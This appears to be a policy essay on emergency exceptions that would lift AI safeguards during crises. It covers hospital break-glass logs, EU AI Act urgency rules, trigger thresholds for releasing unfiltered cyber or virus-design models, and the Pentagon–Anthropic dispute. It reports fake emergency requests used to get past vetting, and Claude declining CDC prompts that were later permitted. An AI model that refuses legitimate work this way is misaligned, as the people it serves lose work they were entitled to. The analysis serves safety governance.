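Hospitals provide much better data, because their record systems log every use of the exception. They also have a strong reason to let staff override the rules. In most safety-critical systems, the principle is to deny access when in doubt, but in health care it is to allow access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, draws this contrast from Lillian Røstad's earlier research.

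Norwegian hospitals had two exceptions to the normal access limits, one for emergencies and a more general one for staff with a legitimate but unforeseen need, such as a doctor answering a question about a former patient. One widely used system called emergency access "blue light", after the lights on an ambulance, and the general exception "green light". In both cases the user typically gave a reason, which the system recorded for later review.

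Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed staff use of such exceptions in the access logs of a hospital record system. They concluded that the uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, noted from the pair's presentation that about 25% of accesses were exceptions, concentrated in certain wards. Hystad cites Røstad's later work for a figure of 17%, from one month at eight hospitals in central Norway that used the same Siemens software. Both figures may come from the same log, with different definitions of an access. By either figure, staff used the exception for at least one access in six.

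*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* summarises a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves and opened about half of 100,000 patients' records in this way.

The main cause seems to have been that the access rules did not fit the way hospitals work. Staff were given access to the records of patients in their own ward or department, but patients move between departments and their paperwork follows later. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), therefore recommended tying access to the course of a patient's treatment.

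Hystad obtained data from a hospital trust in southern Norway that had introduced something similar in October 2012, when it had about 6,600 users. The new system automatically opened a patient's record to staff involved in a decision about the patient's care. In August and September 2013, staff still used an exception 33,577 times. The thesis has no figures from before the change, so the reform may have reduced the number of exceptions, but it did not make them rare.

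The reasons staff selected were mostly routine:

| Reason selected | Uses in two months |
|---|---|
| Internal checks and quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers and insurers | 4,375 |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 |
| All others | 4,323 |

Emergency access made up about half of one per cent of all access. Most of the people who used it repeatedly were doing office work. Secretaries used an exception about 20 times each on average, compared with fewer than eight times for senior doctors.

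In the Norwegian data, staff overused the exception meant for ordinary work but rarely used the one reserved for emergencies, so these figures do not show that any emergency override will become routine, as they are often taken to. An AI developer that offered only an emergency override would probably see it overused, because users with ordinary problems would have no other option. LatchBio's refusal tests suggest that there could be many such users. A separate button for reporting a mistaken refusal would keep those complaints out of the emergency log.

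### Why nobody could review the log

Every use left a record, but Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to review each one, because the log was huge and many of the reasons were predefined or uninformative. At the trust in southern Norway, staff used exceptions about 550 times a day. If each review took five minutes, the trust would need six full-time reviewers every day of the week, while the three daily uses of emergency access would take 15 minutes in total. The Norwegian health sector's security code, as summarised in *Fact sheet 14*, requires staff to justify each emergency access and the hospital to follow it up as a deviation from normal procedure, which a hospital can do for three cases a day but not for 550.

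Frequent use also made the reasons less reliable. In an earlier project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose the reason they gave. Of the 17 frequent users the project team interviewed, about half found the procedure irritating, and the other half said you get used to it.

Norway's Auditor General found similar problems at four large hospital trusts, including those in Oslo and Bergen. According to Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, the record systems accepted any word or character as a reason. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and most of the few checks happened because a patient had asked. The auditors concluded that the hospitals would discover snooping almost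 by chance. The hospitals had justified wide staff access partly by saying that they logged everything, so failing to check the logs removed the main safeguard.

At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's use of the exception also opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours, across general medicine and psychiatry. In two of the four trusts, staff had borrowed each other's logins, so the wrong person could appear in the log. An AI exception could fail in the same ways if an activation unlocks a whole workspace or if a company's responders share one emergency account.

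Logging can deter honest users too. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. In a hospital, this can harm a patient. An incident responder who expects every request to look suspicious may likewise use an unsupervised model instead of the supervised one.

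### What helped

Researchers have tried to make the review manageable, discourage misuse and remove the need for exceptions, but few have measured whether staff then used exceptions less.

Removing the need for exceptions means using the log to find where the ordinary rules fall short. Røstad and Edsberg found that only a minority of the reasons staff gave were informative, but those indicated which needs the ordinary rules should cover. A hospital can take this too far. The trust in southern Norway gave staff wider normal access than it had planned, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Wider access leaves fewer entries to check, but it also lets more people open a record without giving a reason.

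Software can filter out the accesses that need no explanation from a person. In Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), a program looks for a link between the patient and the employee, such as an appointment, and turns it into a sentence that a patient or an auditor can read. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses. At Rikshospitalet, which recorded more than a million look-ups in October 2010, the remaining 6% would still be about 60,000 a month. An appointment also makes an access plausible without proving that it was necessary.

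Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns. Oslo University Hospital ran a pilot, completed in 2012, in which software scored about 7.3 million look-ups against eight scenarios of unusual behaviour. It gave 150 especially high scores, and managers followed up 29, which is a workload a hospital can handle. But Hystad does not report how many improper look-ups the software missed, and no Norwegian hospital was routinely using such a program at the time.

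The clearest effect was in a trial of email warnings at a large American academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees who had opened records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. Four of these employees (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email.

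The gap is large, but the trial concerned snooping rather than break-glass access. Almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as before, so the email may mainly have stopped people from following one person's case. Jiang and colleagues label the trial non-randomised, although they describe choosing the recipients at random. One of the researchers works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. Even so, the result suggests that a quick response can deter people without severe punishment, since the hospital took no disciplinary action until the trial was over.

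A system can also warn users before it gives them access. According to *FROM LEGISLATION TO PRACTICE*, a Portuguese hospital added a break-glass step to its genetic reports, and judging by its logs, the step seems to have kept more unauthorised people out. Such a step works best when users seldom see it, since the frequent users at Rikshospitalet had learned to click through theirs.

Denmark also involves the patient. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes how patients receive a letter when a family doctor or specialist with no known treatment relationship has opened their record. Auditors also check a random sample of the logs and find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence. The patient often knows at once whether the doctor had a reason, while a hospital auditor could take an hour to find out. In an AI exception,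 the closest equivalent would be to notify the owner of the system that a responder examined, but there is no equivalent person to notify when a laboratory uses a model to study a virus.

Newer designs try to limit the access that an emergency exception grants. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), an emergency request produces a signed digital token that specifies which medical records the user may see and for how long. The system selects the smallest set of records relevant to the apparent emergency. A developer could issue a similar token for a model, although it is harder to infer a request's purpose from its wording than a medical record's contents from its label.

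### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act let authorities use an AI system first and seek permission afterwards. Article 46 concerns high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in policing, critical infrastructure and essential services. Before such a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

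A national market surveillance authority can permit a specific system before the assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, so the article relaxes only the procedure, as US surveillance law does. It then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

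Police and civil protection authorities can start without even this permission if they have an urgent and exceptional reason of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request the permission during or after use "without undue delay", but the article sets no limit in hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all results and outputs.

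Article 5 has a stricter version for live biometric identification, such as matching the faces of people in a street against a watch list. It bans police from doing this in public places except to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The member state must also have passed a law allowing it. Each use normally needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In a justified case of urgency, police may begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs.

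Article 5's rules on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until these duties apply, Article 46 has little practical effect, because the assessment it relaxes is not yet compulsory. The 2028 date matters little for Article 46, because many of those products follow the emergency provisions of their own product laws instead.

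The duty to discard outputs works better for evidence than for actions. Police can delete a list of matched faces, though an officer may remember a name. A rescue service cannot undo sending its boats where an AI system directed them. If the rule covered cyber defence, a refusal might require a water utility to remove a repair that a model had helped write. An AI exception would need to distinguish outputs that users must delete, such as a working exploit, from repairs they may keep.

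Neither article requires a developer to release a capability it has withheld. Article 46 removes a legal obstacle to using a system that the authority already has or can obtain, and Article 5 lifts a ban on a particular police use. A civil protection agency could not use Article 46 to make Anthropic give it access to Mythos or to make OpenAI turn off a filter. Most of the relevant work also falls outside the high-risk category. The act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter that requires no conformity assessment, and one of its recitals excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk in critical infrastructure. Lawmakers could still copy the structure of the two articles when drafting an exception for withheld capabilities.

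### What makes acting first tolerable

An independent reviewer seems to matter more than a detailed log. The nuclear plant notifies a regulator within an hour, a judge rules on emergency surveillance, and a court or an independent authority decides on live identification in the EU. In the Norwegian hospitals, the organisation that granted the exception also used it and was supposed to review its use, but hardly did. High volume was part of the reason, but the four trusts also had little incentive to look for embarrassing cases.

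How often people use an exception also depends on who can invoke it. A nuclear plant relies on a few senior operators who could lose their licences, whereas thousands of hospital employees could authorise themselves. An AI exception that any employee of a member company could activate would resemble the hospital arrangement. Limiting activation to two or three named people at each organisation would keep activations down and give the reviewer someone to question.

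A short deadline is easier to meet for a report than for a full justification. The NRC requires a notice within an hour and a written account within 60 days. Under Article 5, police must submit a request within 24 hours, while the surveillance act allows seven days for a complete application. For AI, the developer's system could send the first notice automatically, since it immediately detects when someone uses the override. The user could write the explanation after the worst of the incident is over.

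Penalties are harder to set. A pilot or reactor operator can lose a licence, and the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 5. But each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities, so a police force that misuses the urgent route may pay nothing. Severe penalties for honest mistakes would produce the caution that the Norwegian surveys found. It would be better to punish concealment, false reasons and use outside the emergency, and to judge reasonable but mistaken decisions by what was apparent at the time, as the nuclear rule does.

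An emergency exception stays rare if the ordinary rules already cover ordinary work. If it is used too often for reviewers to read every case, the developer should require approval in advance until it has found out why.

Permission to act first suits a responder who needs help reading an attacker's code. But a model's answer cannot be taken back once given, so a request to redesign part of a dangerous virus should wait for another person's approval, however urgent the outbreak.

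## Defining the trigger

Drafters use the trigger to set how much evidence is needed to open an exception. That amount should depend on how dangerous the released capability is. Reading an attacker's log is far less dangerous than redesigning a virus, so it should require less evidence.

A trigger can be an official declaration, a measurable event, the judgement of an expert panel, or a request from a responder the developer has already vetted.

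### Official declarations

On 17 May 2026 the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency of international concern. The evidence was thin. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, two in Kampala and 246 suspected cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the count. A further case in Kinshasa was negative when retested, and WHO corrected its statement the same day.

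Earlier Directors-General had always convened a committee of experts before declaring such an emergency. This Director-General declared it first, and the committee agreed two days later, as WHO (2026) reported at a briefing on 20 May. The declaration was quick by official standards, but it still came late because the virus had been circulating before anyone detected it.

Other organisations already use WHO's declarations as a trigger. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which promotes a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days, started the count on 17 May, according to its *Day Zero* (2026). Africa's disease control agency was then still consulting its experts on whether to declare a continental emergency. An exception has to specify which body's declaration counts, and it will take effect sooner if any of several bodies can trigger it.

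Cyber agencies sometimes declare an emergency before any harm occurs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive about a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, although it knew of no attacks using the flaw. But a February 2026 directive about a flaw in Cisco network management equipment came very late. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, found evidence that attackers had been active for at least three years. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) then gave cloud providers two days to act.

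An outsider would find it hard to fake an emergency declaration, because they would have to deceive an agency with its own investigators. Governments can delay one, though, and a government that expects other countries to close their borders has a reason to report an outbreak late. WHO thanked two countries for their frankness and urged others not to close their borders, since closures can damage local economies.

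### Measurable events

The obvious measurable trigger in cybersecurity is confirmed exploitation, meaning proof that attackers are using a flaw. CISA keeps a catalogue of such flaws. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created it, requires "reliable evidence" of active use by a threat actor.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs on up to 70% of websites, show how long that evidence can take to emerge. The maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026. On that day CISA had seen no exploitation, while the National Security Agency thought attackers would probably weaponise the flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. But the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, reported thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the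 announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions later.

CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October. Three days earlier the security firm CrowdStrike had still seen only probing and failed attempts, as MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws* reports. Some defenders had known about the problem for much longer. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes two months of private work by the maintainers, OpenAI, security firms and government agencies before the disclosure. Depending on its wording, a trigger could thus have opened an exception at very different times:

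| Event named in the trigger | When the exception would have opened |
|---|---|
| Maintainers privately confirm a critical flaw | Probably around late August |
| A large network operator sees attempted attacks | Hours before the public announcement |
| Maintainers publish a fix for a critical flaw | 21 October |
| CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 26 October |
| CrowdStrike sees a successful attack | Not by 23 October |

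Activating the exception once a flaw is privately confirmed gives defenders the most time, but doing so for hundreds of organisations would also alert attackers that the flaw exists. This trigger suits only a small group that can keep the flaw secret.

Attempted attacks are a poor trigger because anyone with a network of hijacked computers can produce them. Successful attacks are harder to stage, but an attacker could still break into a poorly defended machine to trigger the exception. Checking that the incident is real would not prevent this, because the break-in would have happened. The exception must therefore give the capability only to people whom the attacker does not control.

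In its June 2026 directive, CISA (2026) ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do once inside. A trigger could require high scores on exposure and damage alone. Experts can assess both on the day they learn of the flaw, so the exception would not have to wait for attackers to exploit it.

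Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, used ten AI incidents to test a related set of criteria for when an incident should reach international officials. They argue that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are mostly triggered by confirmed harm, and so miss cases in which a developer sees the danger but not its result. They would act before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely otherwise, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. They model this on WHO's list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that a country must report even if it has only one case.

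These conditions are for raising an alarm. A false alarm wastes some officials' time, but a mistaken release can itself do damage, so a trigger that is good enough for a report may be too loose for an exception.

The same work warns against judging incidents one at a time. If one flaw lets attackers into thirty small water companies, none of the break-ins may look like a national emergency on its own. EU rules for banks and other financial firms therefore count incidents with the same root cause together. They also set thresholds that a firm can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. SB 53 sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and an emergency exception with similar thresholds would open after most of the harm was done.

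### Expert panels

A panel can weigh evidence that no formula covers, such as a strange cluster of pneumonia cases. But it needs time to meet, and its members may disagree. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block action. Even a quick panel may be too slow. WHO's Ebola committee met within two days of the declaration, but the Director-General had judged the need too urgent to wait for it.

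Panels are also open to lobbying, and whoever appoints the members can influence the result. A deadline helps prevent delay if the exception states what happens when the panel misses it.

### Requests from vetted responders

A developer can open an exception within minutes when someone it already knows requests one. The likely error is that exceptions will be used too often, as in the Norwegian hospitals, where staff routinely authorised themselves.

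Fraud is the greater danger. In the United States, police can send a technology company an emergency data request to obtain a user's details without a warrant when someone is in imminent danger. Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake Emergency Data Requests used to acquire PII* explains that the practice relies on implied trust that only authorised officers send these requests. Criminals broke into police email accounts to send fake ones. Schneier's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* recounts that some invented human trafficking cases, and one wrote that a person would "suffer greatly or die" without the data. Krebs on Security (2024) found sellers on crime forums offering access to hacked government accounts for this purpose. Some also claimed to sell accounts at a company that screens out fake requests.

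A developer that grants access to a hacking model on the basis of an email alone would invite the same trade. It should call the requester back on a number it recorded during vetting, and ask for something that an impostor with a stolen password would lack, such as a case number that a national cyber agency can confirm. It is harder to detect during the incident whether a genuine responder is exaggerating the emergency, so the developer has to rely on the later review to discourage this.

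| Trigger | Speed | Likely error | How someone could abuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official declaration | Days or longer after the first signs | Opens too late | A government delays it, or declares for political reasons | Accept declarations from several bodies |
| Measurable event | Hours to days, or longer if nobody notices | Misses what nobody measures | Staged attacks | Require two unrelated observers |
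| Expert panel | Days to months | Opens too late, or deadlocks | Lobbying, choice of members | Set a deadline and a default |
| Vetted responder's request | Minutes | Opens too often | Stolen accounts, invented or exaggerated threats | Call back; ask for outside confirmation |

### The activation threshold

Whichever evidence a trigger uses, the drafters have to decide how strong it must be. Let *p* be the probability that the crisis is real, *B* the harm that activating early would avert if it is, and *C* the expected harm from misuse, theft or mistakes once the exception is active. (In the earlier comparison with standing access, *p* was the chance that a user misuses the capability. That chance is now part of *C*.) Activation averts *pB* on average and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when

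*pB* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*.

The activation threshold is the ratio *C*/*B*. Both quantities must be in the same unit, and *C* should include only harm that attackers could not have caused with tools they already had.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in common web-server software, and an exception would give 40 vetted hosting companies a model without cyber filters for a week. All numbers in these examples are illustrative. Early help would avert $200 million of damage, but there is a 1% chance that someone steals or misuses the access and causes $400 million of damage. Then *C* is $4 million and the threshold is 4/200, or 2%, so the exception should open even if 19 out of 20 such alarms prove false.

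This result assumes that misuse is equally likely in real and false alarms. If criminals fake emergencies to obtain the capability, false alarms are more dangerous. Let *C*₁ be the expected misuse harm in a real crisis and *C*₀ the expected misuse harm in a false alarm. Activation is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds *pC*₁ + (1 − *p*)*C*₀, which gives a threshold of *C*₀/(*B* − *C*₁ + *C*₀). With *C*₁ still at $4 million and *C*₀ at $50 million, the threshold rises from 2% to about 20%. Checking who is asking can therefore be as important as confirming that the crisis is real.

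In biology, the same rule can forbid a release altogether. Suppose that hospitals in an outbreak ask for direct use of a model that can redesign viruses, and that this would save 2,000 lives but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an engineered pandemic that kills 50 million people. The expected misuse harm, *C*, is 5,000 deaths, so the threshold for *p* is 5,000/2,000, or 2.5. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, even complete certainty about the outbreak would not justify the release.

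The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, *C* would fall to 500 deaths and the threshold to 25%. Drafters should record which estimate they used and who made it, so that others can challenge it before a crisis.

A different form of access may also pass where direct release fails. Suppose an approved laboratory runs the model for the hospitals and returns only results it has checked. This might save 1,200 lives instead of 2,000 and reduce the chance of a pandemic to one in a million. *C* would then be 50 deaths and the threshold about 4%.

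### The cost of waiting a day

Officials who are unsure will want to wait for better evidence. Let *D* be the part of *B* that a day's delay would lose, and suppose that by tomorrow everyone will know whether the crisis is real. Waiting avoids the misuse risk *C* if the alarm is false, and loses *D* if it is true. Acting now is therefore better when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

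In the web-server example, suppose that a day's delay loses $80 million of the $200 million benefit. Acting at once is then better if the chance that the crisis is real exceeds 4/84, or about 5%. At a 10% chance, acting now yields a net benefit of $16 million on average, and waiting yields $11.6 million. At a 3% chance, waiting is better, at about $3.5 million against $2 million.

The formula overstates the value of waiting, because one day rarely resolves the uncertainty. The public evidence on PHP was still mixed two days after the fix. The first day can also be the most harmful, as Cloudflare's figures suggest. Officials should need a specific reason to delay a release with a low *C*.

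### Biosecurity Data Levels and their outbreak exception

The one explicit proposal for an emergency exception in AI biosecurity concerns data for training models rather than access to finished ones. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes leaving most biological data open and restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data that could help AI systems design dangerous viruses.

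*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping group, gives the details. It sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
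| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
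| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than known natural strains | Screening beforehand, with the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and may take out only results that someone has checked. The proposal rests on early evidence that viral data affect how well models perform. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. Further training on sequences from human viruses then improved Evo 2's predictions. The companion paper calls its categories preliminary and notes that some models can predict how well a virus will thrive using only sequences.

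The Science article recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. The companion paper more firmly states that policymakers should remove the restrictions for pathogens causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". It does not define "significant" or set a deadline for the decision. This fits poorly with the paper's own principle that data rules should leave little room for subjective judgement.

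Elsewhere, the paper notes that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and it recommends guaranteed timelines and a right of appeal. It also proposes an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. An outbreak clause could include a similar guaranteed timeline, but the limit would have to be set in hours.

### Turner's objection from COVID-19

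Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia supports the framework but doubts that its exception would take effect in time. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner applies the framework to the first months of 2020. Much of the early research measured how mutations in the spike protein affected the virus's ability to bind to human cells, enter them and escape antibodies. Turner expects such data to fall under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

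Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Had the restrictions been in place, an expert panel would have had to decide whether a respiratory virus justified lifting them without knowing how far it would spread, and the panel might not yet have convened. Turner argues that even modest delays could have slowed vaccines, tests and the epidemiological models that informed early public health measures.

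Turner thinks open data matter most when the security case for restricting them is also strongest. Turner therefore asks for outbreak exceptions that work quickly and do not depend on bureaucratic deliberation during the outbreak.

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, well before it used the word "pandemic". An exception tied to that declaration would still have opened 20 days after the virus's genome was published. Moderna had already settled on its vaccine's sequence by 13 January.

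However, Moderna's example is weaker evidence about the restricted data. The company worked from the genome and earlier research on related coronaviruses. A genome alone would fall under BDL-1, where a scientist needs managed access but not a panel's approval. The objection applies more strongly to the later studies of mutations and to the earlier coronavirus research, some of which the framework might have restricted had it existed then.

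### Graded and provisional triggers

One reply to Turner is to allow a small release on weak evidence and a larger one as the evidence gets stronger. On 10 January 2020, the genome of a new virus from a cluster of pneumonia patients could have triggered the release of BDL-1 and BDL-2 data to any identifiable laboratory. On 20 January, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus spread between people, which could have given more laboratories access to BDL-3 data in secure environments. The declaration on 30 January could have widened access again. These stages were chosen with hindsight, and many clusters that never become pandemics would also trigger the first one. Those false alarms are acceptable if the first release is small, because a low *C* gives a low threshold.

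Automatic provisional activation allows an exception to begin before a committee has convened. A measurable event opens the exception for, say, 72 hours, and a panel then confirms or ends it. WHO followed a similar order in May 2026, when its committee reviewed an emergency that already existed. The drafters must decide what happens if the panel fails to meet in time. Ending access would cause the delay that Turner fears, while continuing it would prolong the exception without review. Allowing one automatic renewal, for low-risk releases only, would limit both problems.

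Neither reply justifies posting the most dangerous data openly for 72 hours. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once they reach the open web. Jassi Pannu, a senior member of the group behind the data levels, wants legitimate researchers to have access, but not through anonymous downloads. For BDL-4 data, a provisional activation should therefore admit more people to the secure environment but keep the data inside it. Laboratories that expect to need the environment should have standing access, so that they don't have to wait for the panel.

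### Drafting and testing the wording

A cyber trigger with two stages might read as follows:

- **Stage 1** opens for 72 hours when the maintainers of a program on an agreed list confirm a flaw that lets an outsider run code without logging in. It covers responders the developer has already vetted.
- **Stage 2** opens for 14 days when two organisations with different owners report successful attacks through the flaw, or when the national cyber agency issues an emergency directive. It adds responders for whom the agency vouches.
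- Attempted attacks, press reports and the applicant's own account do not count as evidence for either stage.

Gomez and colleagues found that a trigger works only if someone has the data it requires and everyone understands its terms the same way. Drafters should therefore ask, for each condition, who would know that it has been met and how soon. In this draft, the maintainers know about the flaw first, so they need a secure way to tell the developer. Victims know about successful attacks but may prefer not to disclose them.

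Testing the trigger against past incidents reveals other gaps. In the PHP case, stage 1 would have opened around late August and closed long before the fix was ready, so the people preparing the fix would have needed standing access. Stage 2 would have stayed closed on 21 October, because the agencies issued an urgent warning that day rather than an emergency directive, and CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack. Adding "or tells all organisations to patch immediately" to the stage 2 trigger would have opened it in time.

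The replay should include different kinds of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. A trigger that names one disease or one type of attack could fail in the same way. But no wording could have opened an exception for the Cisco flaw during the years when defenders did not know that anyone was exploiting it.

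## Deciding who can activate the exception

A trigger sets the conditions for an exception, but someone has to decide whether those conditions are met. The developer, the government, or both together could decide, or a vetted user could activate the exception alone and answer for it later. In their dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic never agreed on who decides.

### The missile question

The US Defense Department had used versions of Anthropic's Claude built for national security work since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to replace all its limits on military use of these models with permission for "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic agreed to drop all the limits except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

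During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for US soil and its models could stop them. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange on 24 February, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A company spokesman called the claim that officials would have to ask permission "patently false".

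*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer later that week, describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. The story is the source of the usually quoted reply, "You could call us and we'd work it out". This is how a defence official characterised Amodei's answer, and Anthropic denied that he gave it.

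In NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, a senior Pentagon official says Anthropic was willing to lift its restrictions if called on, but that the Pentagon's leaders did not want to be beholden to a private company. Another person familiar with the talks says Anthropic agreed in December to allow missile and cyber defence. Anthropic's denial is narrower here, rejecting the suggestion that the Pentagon would have to call the company for each missile defence operation.

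Michael gave the court his own version in a declaration of 24 March. He said Anthropic's leaders stated on 4 December 2025 that the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's red lines. The Post reported that the meeting took place in January.

Michael's declaration concerns exceptions to the red lines in general, while Anthropic's denials concern missile defence. Both accounts could be accurate if the company offered a written exception for missile defence and said that any other departure would need a call. That is a guess, but it fits what each side has put on record.

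### A phone call could not have changed the model

The limits on military use of Claude were purely contractual. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or switch it off. A missile crew could therefore have used Claude without calling anyone, and any legal dispute would have come later. This differs from all five layers of restriction described earlier, because a contract doesn't stop the user from acting and only provides for consequences afterwards.

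Claude's training was a separate obstacle. If Claude had refused to help with an interception, Amodei's permission over the phone would not have changed that. Anthropic can alter a deployed model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it in operations.

In 2025 Claude had similarly declined some prompts from another part of government, the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the CDC's work possible. This episode may be the source of the press reports about hantavirus, although the outbreak came only in 2026. The court's order doesn't date the refusals or the fix, so the episode is little help in judging how quickly an ad hoc waiver can be arranged.

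A call during the attack could thus have supplied only legal permission, which the parties could have written into the contract months before.

### The ultimatum, the ban and the courts

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act, a Cold War-era law, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts disagreed about whether the act could force an AI company to share its systems. Amodei replied that the threats were "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’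 on Anthropic*).

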